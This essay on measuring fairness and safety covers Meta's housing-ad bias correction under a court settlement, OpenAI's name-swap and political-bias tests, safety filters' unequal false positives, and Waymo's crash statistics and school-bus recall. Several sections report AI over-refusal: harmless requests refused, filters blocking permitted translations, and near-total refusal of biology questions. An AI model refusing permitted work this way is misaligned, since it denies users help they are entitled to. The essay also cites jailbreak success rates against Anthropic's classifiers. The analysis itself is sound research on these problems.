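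Guidehouse's March 2024 report describes how questions about the synthetic-data tests led Meta to discover a fault in its sampling tool. In late 2023, only 89.8% of samples contained at least three-quarters of the people requested, instead of the expected 99.9%. Guidehouse estimated that the fault had not changed whether Meta met its targets, but the margin was small. Of the ads with 300 or more impressions, 81.3% met the 10% limit for race, and the requirement was 80.1%. Meta replaced the tool in January 2024. In the next review, Guidehouse found that Meta had left out some housing ads that carried a second category label, such as credit, but adding them back did not change whether Meta met its targets.

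Guidehouse's standard for sample size seems too lenient. It treated a sample of 385 people as adequate because the margin of error is plus or minus five percentage points, but an error of that size in the baseline is as large as the stricter limit on distance. The usual sample of 6,000 has a margin of about 1.3 points. Meta draws samples daily, so errors partly average out for ads that run for several days, but not for short campaigns.

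The supervision was also much slower than the system it supervised. Ad delivery could change within hours, but Guidehouse's report on the period ending 31 August 2024 is dated 30 October. The agreement provided for a formal dispute after Meta had missed its targets in two consecutive periods, which together last eight months.

### Meeting the target without helping anyone

Imana and colleagues identify three weaknesses in the settlement's terms. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), an explainer for lawyers and enforcement agencies published by the advocacy group Upturn, lists the same three. It draws on the same research, so it isn't independent support.

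The metric's most basic weakness is that it counts impressions instead of people. If Meta shows an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, each sex gets half the impressions, and the ad gets a perfect score if its eligible audience is evenly split. Counting impressions has some merit, because the auction allocates impressions and people may need to see an ad more than once to remember it. But the hundredth view is surely worth much less than the first. Imana and colleagues recommend measuring reach, the number of different people who see the ad.

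Meta could also meet the target by levelling down, which means reducing access for better-served groups without increasing it for anyone else. In the worked example, Black users received 400 of the 2,000 impressions. If Meta kept those 400 and cut impressions to 267 for Hispanic users, 600 for White users and 67 for the "Other" group, the distance would fall from 12% to zero. But the ad would lose a third of its impressions, and Black users would gain none. The settlement doesn't include a guardrail on total reach, which would rule this out.

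Finally, coverage gives every ad the same weight, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million. To estimate how much this could matter, Imana and colleagues sampled nearly 33,000 political ads that ran on Meta's platforms in 2024 and received 1.3 billion impressions. The race target lets 19% of larger ads exceed the 10% limit. If these were the largest 19% of ads in the sample, they would account for 78.9% of all impressions. The target also lets 39% exceed the 5% limit, and these could account for 90.3% of impressions.

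These figures show what the terms permit, and there is no evidence that Meta exempted its largest ads. Guidehouse's results point slightly the other way, since coverage was higher among ads with more than 1,000 impressions than in the wider group that also included smaller ads. But 1,000 impressions is very few, and those results could miss an exemption for ads with a million. Reporting coverage separately for several sizes of ad, as Imana and colleagues suggest, would settle the question with little extra work.

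Ebadolahi adds that the system covers only sex and race, and only one at a time. Suppose Black men, Black women, White men and White women each make up a quarter of an ad's eligible audience. Black men and White women could each get 45% of the impressions, and the other two groups 5% each. Half the impressions would still go to women and half to Black users, so both distances would be zero, even though Black women would have received only a fifth of the impressions proportional to their share of the audience.

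### The same ad with and without the system

Guidehouse's figures cover only ads delivered with the system on. Measuring the system's effect requires running the same ad without it, which Imana and colleagues did as ordinary advertisers.

The researchers used six ads, for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. None was a housing ad, because Meta requires advertisers to label real housing ads and may reject those without a label. The researchers ran each ad once with the housing label, which they inferred would switch the system on, and once without it. Each version ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20. They built their audiences from North Carolina's public voter records, which list race and sex, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, White men and White women.

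Meta doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people who saw an ad, but it reports their region. The researchers therefore made each list with only Black voters from some regions and only White voters from the others, then used the regional figures to infer race. They ran three repeats of each ad for race and three for sex, which gave them 36 pairs.

The system worked as intended on its own metric. In all 18 pairs, the distance for race was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it, falling below 5% in 15 pairs. The distance for sex needed less correction, since 15 of 18 ads were below 5% even without the system.

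The baseline in these comparisons is partly circular. The researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them from the average delivery of ads with the system switched on, which makes those ads look close to the target. A separate check supports the estimate. Based on how many voters on each list Meta had matched to accounts, the matched audience was about 43% Black, compared with 42% of the audience that saw the ads with the system on.

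The system reduced the average number of people who saw an ad by 9.82% and raised the average cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12.02%. These are nearly the same finding, since reaching 9.82% fewer people on a fixed budget raises the cost per person by about 11%. For the hair-product ad, which Meta would otherwise have shown mainly to Black women, both groups saw less of the ad with the system on in four of the six comparisons by race or sex.

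A loss of about a tenth is plausible because the system has to win auctions to show ads to people who Meta predicts are less likely to click. But the exact size is uncertain because the budgets were tiny, the ads weren't for housing, and the two versions went to separate audiences, where they may have faced different competition. The housing label could also affect delivery in other ways. Meta doesn't appear to have published a reply.

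The researchers also tested whether the loss was avoidable by splitting each $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one for each combination of race and sex. In the vast majority of comparisons, the split campaigns reached more people in every group than the Variance Reduction System did, at a lower cost per person. Most advertisers couldn't do this, since they don't know the race of their audience and the settlement bars targeting options that describe race. Meta would have to split the budgets itself using its own estimates of race, and errors in those estimates would probably reduce the benefit.

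Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, without the court's targets. Imana and colleagues ran the hair-product ad under those labels too. Its audience was 43% to 44% Black with the housing label, 55% to 60% with the job and credit labels, and 60% to 65% with no label. One ad is weak evidence, but it suggests the binding targets made a difference.

### After 27 June 2026

The agreement was due to expire four years after the court approved it. There is no public sign of an extension, and the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, last updated in November 2025, lists no filing after January 2023, so oversight probably ended on schedule. Neither Meta nor the Justice Department seems to have announced what would happen to the system afterwards.

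The best available evidence is weak. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' policies, compared the 28 June and 1 August 2026 versions of Meta's help page on special ad categories and found no substantive change. Advertisers apparently still had to label their housing ads, but the page doesn't show whether the label still triggers any correction.

The published results stop even earlier. The Justice Department's case page lists no review of any period after August 2024, so almost 22 months of court oversight have no published figures. Guidehouse may well have completed those reviews, but unless they are published, outsiders can't tell whether coverage kept improving. They also have no recent baseline for detecting a decline now that Meta may be free to switch the system off.

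## Equal treatment by chatbots and by their safety filters

Meta had to estimate its users' race before it could check whether housing ads reached each group. A chatbot company can skip this step by assigning typically male and typically female names to the same real requests. Any consistent difference in the answers must then come from the name.

In a 2004 experiment, economists sent out fictitious job applications, and those with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI applied the same method to ChatGPT in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024). They wanted to measure fairness towards the person who is chatting. Most earlier research had looked at AI that judges other people, such as job applicants, but people probably use chatbots more often to write their own CV than to screen someone else's.

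ChatGPT can store a user's name in its memory, and at the time it had access to the name in about 15% of chats.

### Swapping the name

The researchers used 1.1 million English requests that paying ChatGPT users sent in late 2023 and early January 2024. They sorted most of them into 66 common tasks, such as writing a cover letter, and kept a random sample of all requests. They replayed only the first message of each chat, because a user's later messages depend on the chatbot's answers. Six models then wrote new answers for users with different first names, drawn from a pool of 350.

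GPT-4o compared the answers in pairs. At first the researchers told it which group had received each answer, and it labelled almost any difference a harmful stereotype. It often gave the same pair that label again when they swapped the groups, which was inconsistent, so they hid the groups. GPT-4o then had to say whether giving the first answer to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would be, or whether neither would.

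Chatbots also vary their answers at random, which can look like bias. One user asked for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If ChatGPT picks each meaning half the time for everyone, a quarter of random pairs will give education to the woman and engineering to the man. Another quarter will do the opposite. The metric subtracts one from the other:

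net stereotype rate = share of pairs that fit the stereotype − share of pairs that reverse it

Here the difference is 25% − 25% = 0. If women got the education answer 60% of the time and men 40%, it would be (0.6 × 0.6) − (0.4 × 0.4), or 20%.

On random requests, the net rate for gender was below 0.1% for every model, but it was higher for open-ended tasks. When users asked for a story, the rate exceeded 2% for the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, while the newer models stayed below 1% on every task. The researchers found no significant differences in answer quality by gender or race. For GPT-4o mini, the rate was about twice as high when the name came from ChatGPT's memory as when it came from the user's custom instructions, so a test has to supply the name in the same way as the real product.

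Human raters then judged a small set of answers to public prompts. The table shows how closely the grader matched their average rating.

| Comparison | Correlation with human ratings | Same direction as human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 90% |
| Asian and White | 0.75 | 68% |
| Black and White | 0.67 | 74% |
| Hispanic and White | 0.34 | 42% |

The gender results are therefore fairly trustworthy, but the Hispanic results are not. The last column makes the grader look worse than it is, because many ratings were close to zero and their direction meant little. Eloundou and colleagues also tried graders from other companies and concluded that none agreed substantially better with people. That seems too pessimistic for the Hispanic comparison, where the largest Llama model reached a correlation of 0.69, double GPT-4o's.

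The method's bigger limitation is that it gives every invented user the same words. Real groups differ in how they write and what they ask about, and a chatbot may treat them differently for those reasons. It could pass the name test and still give worse answers to people who write in a second language. Names may also be a weak signal. According to *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026), differences between groups come mainly from users' explicit descriptions of themselves, and models don't seem to connect those descriptions with names.

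### From real traffic to a fixed test

In its April 2026 safety report on GPT-5.5, OpenAI describes a revised version of the name test. It uses more than 600 prompts, chosen because an older model, GPT-4o mini, had shown a lot of bias on them. The user gives a name and then asks for something, such as a fairytale. GPT-4o still grades the responses, and the test compares only male and female names. The grader is most reliable on that comparison, but the test leaves out race.

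OpenAI considers the prompts about ten times harder than ordinary traffic, so it divides the score by ten. The result was 0.0128 for GPT-5.1, 0.00997 for GPT-5.2, 0.0088 for GPT-5.4 and 0.0112 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI places the 27% rise from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 within the margin of error, so the test would be a poor early warning of changes that size.

Even after the division, these scores correspond to a stereotype rate of about 1%, whereas the 2024 study found less than 0.1% on random requests. The prompts may be closer to a hundred times harder than ordinary traffic, or stating the name in the conversation may have a stronger effect. OpenAI's description doesn't explain the difference, so the scores are better for comparing models than for estimating what users experience. OpenAI's July 2026 report on GPT-5.6 uses the same test.

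### Political bias

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* applied a similar idea to politics. The company wrote about 500 questions, five for each of 100 topics, ranging from liberal and emotionally charged through neutral to conservative and emotionally charged. A model's tone may follow the user's, but its reasoning and coverage shouldn't depend on the slant of the question.

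The grader, GPT-5 in its "thinking" mode, scored each answer from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's political viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side where several are legitimate
- refusing to discuss a political question without a good reason

The worst bias scores for older models were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3, and GPT-5 scored about 30% lower. Bias appeared mostly in answers to charged questions, and charged liberal questions increased it more than charged conservative ones. Unjustified refusals were rare.

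OpenAI also ran the grader on a sample of production traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias. This figure is less informative than the test scores because most people aren't asking about politics, which OpenAI acknowledges is part of the reason the rate is so low. If 1% of responses concerned politics, up to 1% of those could be biased, and if only 0.1% did, up to 10% could be.

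The live estimate also depends on what counts as "signs". Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity didn't score zero, so there must be a cutoff, but OpenAI doesn't give the cutoff or the sample size. If the grader had flagged nothing, it would still have needed about 30,000 responses to support an upper limit of 0.01% with 95% confidence.

A stronger check would use judges from outside the company. In research that Harrison (2025) describes for Stanford's business school, Republicans and Democrats both perceived a left-leaning slant in language models' answers on contentious topics. This is consistent with OpenAI's estimate, which averages over everything from recipes to code. But a model grader from the same company can't show whether people with different politics would consider an answer fair. Outside checks are especially useful when the government has a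 stake in the result. A July 2025 executive order aimed to keep "woke" AI out of US government use but didn't make clear how companies could comply (Axios, *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet*, 2025).

Anthropic uses a method closer to the name swap. It gives Claude pairs of requests on the same topic from opposing political sides and checks whether the answers differ. It has reported results for each model since February 2025.

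### Whose harmless requests get refused

Chatbots can also treat people unequally by refusing to answer. The chatbot itself may refuse, or a safety filter, usually a separate model, may block the request or flag it for further checks. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) gives the example "How can I not bomb the test at school?", which a filter may flag because of the word "bomb". The relevant metric is the false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests that the filter flags.

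The oldest evidence of unequal filtering concerns dialect. Toxicity filters have long misclassified text in African American English. In *How AI Fails* (2025), a toxicity model wrongly flagged harmless posts in African American English more often than harmless posts in standard American English at every threshold except the extremes, so changing the threshold can't solve the problem.

A similar error could affect satisfaction metrics. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), one emotion classifier had a false-positive rate of 25% on texts with few features of African American Vernacular English and 60% on texts with many. The best models in the study wrongly detected anger and disgust more often, and joy less often, in this dialect. An operator that used such a classifier to find unhappy customers would overestimate anger in some groups.

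Across languages, the evidence points more to missed harm than to false alarms. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) reports that ShieldGemma-27B, an open safety filter from Google, flagged 6% of prompts asking for misinformation in English, 3% in Urdu and none in Igbo. The filter was nearly useless on these prompts in every language, so the gap is small in absolute terms. But a low refusal rate for a group isn't necessarily good news, because the filter may not understand the group's language.

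Other studies vary the identity that a user states. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) found 706 prompts that a model completed for some identities and refused for others, including a harmless fragment about collectivist anarchism. A model that sometimes refuses at random would also produce mixed results, so the researchers ran statistical tests on these prompts and concluded that refusals fell disproportionately on some identities.

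Refusals can also depend on which group a request mentions. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) describes a model that answered the sentence "Judaism is my heritage and my identity" with a refusal to discriminate. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), models refused requests about Mexicans more often than those about any other nationality, and requests about men less often than those about any other gender. In *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025), however, refusals depended more on the type of prompt than on the group.

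Raw refusal rates can exaggerate these gaps. A filter that refuses 90% of toxic prompts and 2% of harmless ones, whichever group they mention, treats all groups alike. But if half the prompts about one group are toxic and only a fifth of those about another, the filter will refuse 46% of prompts about the first group and about 20% of those about the second. After *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* corrected for such differences in toxicity, the largest gaps were 1.16% for Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, and 2.16% for Teuken, a European model.

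Gaps can be much larger in models that refuse often. *VISTA* (2026) tested six models that answer questions about images of people. Qwen2-VL refused 51% of the time when the person was Asian and 35% when the person was Black. Phi-3.5-Vision refused 65% of the time when the person was Asian and 49% when the person was Middle Eastern. The other four models refused at most 2.2% of the time for any group, and their gaps were no larger than one percentage point.

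### Why a filter can't pass every fairness test

Better training can fix a filter that misclassifies messages written in a particular dialect. But if harmful requests are more common in one group than in another, a different kind of unfairness remains even when the filter is equally accurate for both groups.

Let *p* be a group's base rate of harmful requests. The filter correctly flags *p* × sensitivity of all the group's requests. For every correct flag, it raises (1 − precision) ÷ precision false ones. Multiplying these gives the false flags as a share of all requests, and dividing by the harmless share, 1 − *p*, gives the identity

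false-positive rate = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × sensitivity

Suppose a filter has 50% precision and 90% sensitivity in both groups, and 1% of Group A's requests and 2% of Group B's are harmful. Out of 100,000 requests from each group, the filter catches 900 of Group A's 1,000 harmful requests and wrongly flags 900 of its 99,000 harmless ones, or 0.91%. In Group B, it catches 1,800 of 2,000 harmful requests and wrongly flags 1,800 of 98,000 harmless ones, or 1.84%. Harmless users in Group B are about twice as likely to be refused because others in their group send more harmful requests.

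The operator can remove this difference, but only by creating another one. If Group A stays as it is, the choices for Group B are:

| What the operator makes equal | Group B's sensitivity | Group B's precision | Group B's false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and precision | 90% | 50% | 1.84% |
| Sensitivity and false-positive rate | 90% | 67% | 0.91% |
| Precision and false-positive rate | 45% | 50% | 0.91% |

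In the second row, a flag is more likely to be correct for Group B than for Group A. In the third row, the filter misses more than half of Group B's harmful requests. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal, the filter raises no false alarms, or the filter catches no harmful requests.

This result came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to predict reoffending. In 2016 ProPublica reported that the tool had wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as White ones. The tool's maker replied that a high score was about equally accurate for both groups. Alexandra Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) derived the identity above and showed that both sides could be right. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a similar result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination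 of Risk Scores* (2016).

The proofs don't settle which definition to give up. Deborah Hellman, in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), argues that precision is mainly about what to believe about a person, while error rates bear on how to treat people, which is what fairness is about. Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel, in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), object that error rates partly reflect how risk is spread within each group. A group with many borderline cases will have more false alarms even if the decision-maker estimates everyone's risk correctly and applies one cutoff to all. Brian Hedden, in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), imagines a system that predicts each person's coin flip from the exact bias of their coin. He shows that it can violate nearly every statistical criterion, although it seems perfectly fair. The exception is calibration,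 the requirement that a given risk score mean the same chance for every group.

Which fairness measure matters most for a chatbot filter probably depends on what follows a flag. If the filter only blocks the request, it mostly harms harmless users, and a large gap in false-positive rates between groups is hard to justify to them. If a flag can lead to a banned account or a call to the police, precision becomes more important, because each flag is an accusation. In practice, operators seldom know a user's group and would struggle to set different cutoffs for different groups anyway. They also seldom know each group's true rate of harmful requests. If they estimate those rates with the same filter, and it wrongly flags one dialect more often, speakers of that dialect will appear to send more harmful requests.

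Improving the filter is less controversial. If precision rose from 50% to 90% in both groups, the false-positive rates would fall to 0.10% and 0.20%. Group B's rate would still be twice as high, but the gap would shrink from 0.93 percentage points to 0.10.

### What a stricter filter costs, and whom

Most filters give each request a risk score and block those above a cutoff. Lowering the cutoff blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. In an invented example, a filter screens a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful and 100,000 are in a dialect that the filter processes poorly.

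| | Looser filter | Stricter filter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 800 | 950 |
| Harmless requests refused, main dialect | 899 (0.1%) | 4,496 (0.5%) |
| Harmless requests refused, other dialect | 200 (0.2%) | 999 (1.0%) |

The stricter filter catches 150 more harmful requests but also refuses about 4,400 more harmless ones, or about 29 for each additional harmful request caught. That may be worthwhile for requests about biological weapons but not for requests for rude poems. The gap between the dialects also grows from 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points, although the ratio stays the same. A satisfaction score for all users would barely change, as with ChatGPT's safety summaries.

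Live refusal rates are scarce, but Anthropic has published some for its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that block attempts to trick Claude into giving dangerous help. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version cut the success rate of such attempts from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), that version refused 0.38% of production traffic, or 3,800 requests per million, though some of those refusals were presumably correct. The paper adds that the refusal rate and the amount of computation required limited the first version's use.

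*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the next version refused only 0.05% of production traffic and was also harder to trick. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a probe that uses little compute to check Claude's internal activity on every exchange and sends anything suspicious to a stronger classifier. So although a given filter trades safety against user satisfaction, a better filter can improve both.

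Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in cybersecurity-related coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports improvements over GPT-5.6 on both measures, though in offline tests rather than on live traffic.

Average rates can still hide a heavy burden on a few users. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its filters passed risky requests on biology and cybersecurity to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of sessions involved no such switch. But *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, a testing company, found a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions. Most users would have noticed nothing, while a biology teacher might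 have found the new model nearly unusable. Discrimination law doesn't usually cover profession, but an average can hide the same burden on speakers of a dialect or members of a religion.

Mistakes in safety metrics can lead teams to block more legitimate requests. In one test, GPT-5.5 seemed to have become worse at handling hateful content, with a score of 0.868. OpenAI traced the score to requests to translate offensive text, which its rules allow. A team that tightened the filter without checking would have improved the score by refusing permitted translation requests.

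Fairness metrics need a guardrail because, as Eloundou and colleagues observe, "the chatbot which never responds has zero name bias". An operator that tracks gaps between groups should therefore also track how often the chatbot refuses harmless requests from each group.

To estimate a filter's false-positive rate, reviewers only have to read what it blocked. If 100,000 requests arrive in Spanish, the filter blocks 300, and reviewers judge 200 of those harmless, the rate is about 0.2%. Nearly all requests are harmless, so the operator can use the total as the denominator without reading the rest. The operator can repeat the count for each language without asking users who they are. Dialects are harder to separate, and software that tries to identify them will make mistakes. Anthropic's published rates of 0.38% and 0.05% are averages over all users, so they don't show whether refusals fell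 equally for all groups.

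## Robotaxis: how much driving it takes to measure rare crashes

A robotaxi crash that seriously injures someone is easy to detect without searching through logs, but crashes are rare. An operator may have to wait years for enough of them to show whether its cars are safer than human drivers, and a fault that hasn't yet caused a crash doesn't affect the crash rate.

### What a clean record proves

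Suppose a fleet has driven *n* miles without a death. If the true rate is *r* deaths per mile, and every mile carries the same small risk, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*rn*). The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *rn* ≈ 3 and *r* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

A fleet with no deaths in 100 million miles could therefore still have a true rate of up to three deaths per 100 million miles. That is nearly three times the benchmark rate for human drivers in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock from the research organisation RAND. The report puts the human rate at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, based on US figures for 2013. Showing that a fleet's rate is no worse than that takes 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour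 would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one death occurred, the fleet would need about 435 million miles in total.

Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so an operator can judge its injury rate about 70 times sooner than its death rate. The table gives Kalra and Paddock's results for three kinds of event.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles with no event to show a rate no worse | Miles to measure that rate to within 20% | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
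|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million | 65 million |

The last column assumes a fairly small improvement, and a larger one would take fewer miles to detect. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. At the time, Google's self-driving fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, has since driven enough miles to provide substantial evidence about injuries, but it did so by carrying passengers.

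### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Six months earlier, it had reported 170.7 million, so the fleet was adding nearly four million miles a week.

Waymo publishes its crash rates next to the rates it would expect from human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. It counts every crash, whoever was at fault. The crash counts below are calculated from its published rates and differences. The intervals come from a standard Poisson method for counts of rare events and treat the human benchmark as exact.

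| Outcome | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Crash with an airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The reductions vary a lot by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had 404, and seven with pedestrians instead of 93. Rear-end crashes were only 48% lower, at 88 instead of 169, and they make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

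Deaths are still too rare to judge. Kalra and Paddock's rate implies about three deaths in 271.3 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of the threshold. That rate is national and includes freeways and motorcycles, so it is only a rough guide to city driving. Waymo agrees that it lacks the mileage to test deaths separately and counts them together with serious injuries. It also cites simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo ran this offline evaluation itself, and the results are much weaker evidence than its record on the road.

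Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta because it had none there. The zero-event bound supports a crash rate below the human rate in Los Angeles but not in Atlanta, and Austin is borderline. In Los Angeles, Waymo had driven 67.1 million miles, which gives an upper limit of 0.04 crashes per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta, it had driven only 8.6 million miles, so the upper limit is 0.35, which is higher than the human rate of 0.22. An average driver would also have had about a one in seven chance of no such crash over that distance.

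### Which human drivers to compare with

Waymo's own crash rate is easy to calculate by dividing crashes by miles, so most of the work goes into estimating the human rate. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) did this in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study of Waymo's first 56.7 million miles. They started with police-reported crashes and official mileage estimates for the places where Waymo operates. They kept only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road that Waymo uses, and left out freeways.

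The benchmark counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but two crashed vehicles, and Waymo's own rate counts each of its cars involved in a crash. The United States has about 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet with the lower figure would make it look nearly 80% worse than it was.

Where the miles are driven matters even more. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and drive 20% of their miles downtown. Their average is 2.8. A robotaxi company that drives 70% of its miles downtown should be compared with 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2, or 4.8. If its own rate is 3, it is slightly above the unadjusted human average but 38% below the adjusted one. Waymo reweights its human benchmarks this way, using small areas of the map. The resulting human rates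 run from 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Comparing Waymo's whole fleet with the Phoenix rate would shrink the calculated reduction in injury crashes from 82% to 66%.

Waymo corrects the injury benchmark for crashes that human drivers never report to the police. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The benchmarks for airbag deployments and serious injuries have no such correction, which probably makes human drivers look a little safer than they are. Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for time of day because the official mileage figures are annual averages.

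Critics mostly object to comparing robotaxis with the average driver, who is sometimes drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* describes two tougher standards. One is an imaginary driver who is never impaired and always watches the road. The other is the "careful and competent" driver favoured by Phil Koopman, a longtime researcher on self-driving safety. The careful and competent driver would slow down near a chaotic school drop-off, where the attentive one might only react fast. Waymo answers that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover, so their crash rate is unknown. It adds that a comparison with all drivers shows how robotaxis change the status quo. This answer is good if robotaxis replace ordinary driving, but weaker if they mostly replace professional drivers.

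A report from Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans made that comparison for New York. According to the newsletter Changing Lanes, the report found that Waymo's rate of crashes with a death or serious injury was 1.5 times that of the city's ride-hail drivers, but that Waymo had fewer injury crashes overall. Changing Lanes disputes the result and notes that a single incident accounts for a third of the statistical case. If that means there were three crashes, the 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 4.4 times the ride-hail rate, which is too wide to show which group is safer. The report also compares Waymo's driving in other cities with ride-hail driving in New York, and crash rates vary greatly between places.

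Two other objections have better answers. One is that Waymo's cars are newer than most, and newer cars are safer. But when the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo studied insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo's bodily injury claims were 90% lower than for recent models and 92% lower than for all cars. The other is that Waymo's cars sometimes drive empty, so nobody inside can be hurt. That can't explain the result for airbags, which deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

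Outside researchers have checked part of the record. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, a research institute funded by insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles. It found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than among human drivers. Results varied widely by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The study depended on mileage that Waymo chose to share. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that other robotaxi companies don't share theirs, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

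Some of these choices could change the headline figure by ten or fifteen points. But the difference in injury crashes would disappear only if the human benchmark were more than five times too high, and none of the objections would account for an error near that size.

### The school buses

In September 2025, while these crash rates looked excellent, Waymo's cars began driving past stopped school buses. US law requires drivers to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing the road.

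NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of the cause. Waymo's software included a feature to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After that, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the feature made the car drive on, breaking a safety rule.

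On 22 September, Waymo's field monitoring detected a car that slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then proceeded. The company later identified this as the first known event. Separately, the Atlanta station WXIA-TV broadcast video that month of a Waymo car driving around a school bus, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of a media report. Its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reasoned that a fleet covering two million miles a week had probably done the same thing before.

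The most systematic evidence came from cameras on school buses. According to School Transportation News, the Austin school district had fitted them to all 519 of its buses in 2024 to catch drivers who passed illegally. Because the cameras were independent of Waymo, they could record violations that the car's software classified as correct driving. By late November the district had documented 19 violations by Waymo cars. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in one of them, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

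Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. The company installed a fix across the fleet between 5 and 17 November, about two months after the faulty release had spread. The Austin district asked Waymo to stop driving at school pick-up and drop-off times. On 24 November, NHTSA asked whether Waymo would do so and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Eight days later, Waymo decided to recall 3,067 vehicles that already had the new software. But it kept driving at pick-up and drop-off times. It said the fix had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses (Axios, 2025, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*).

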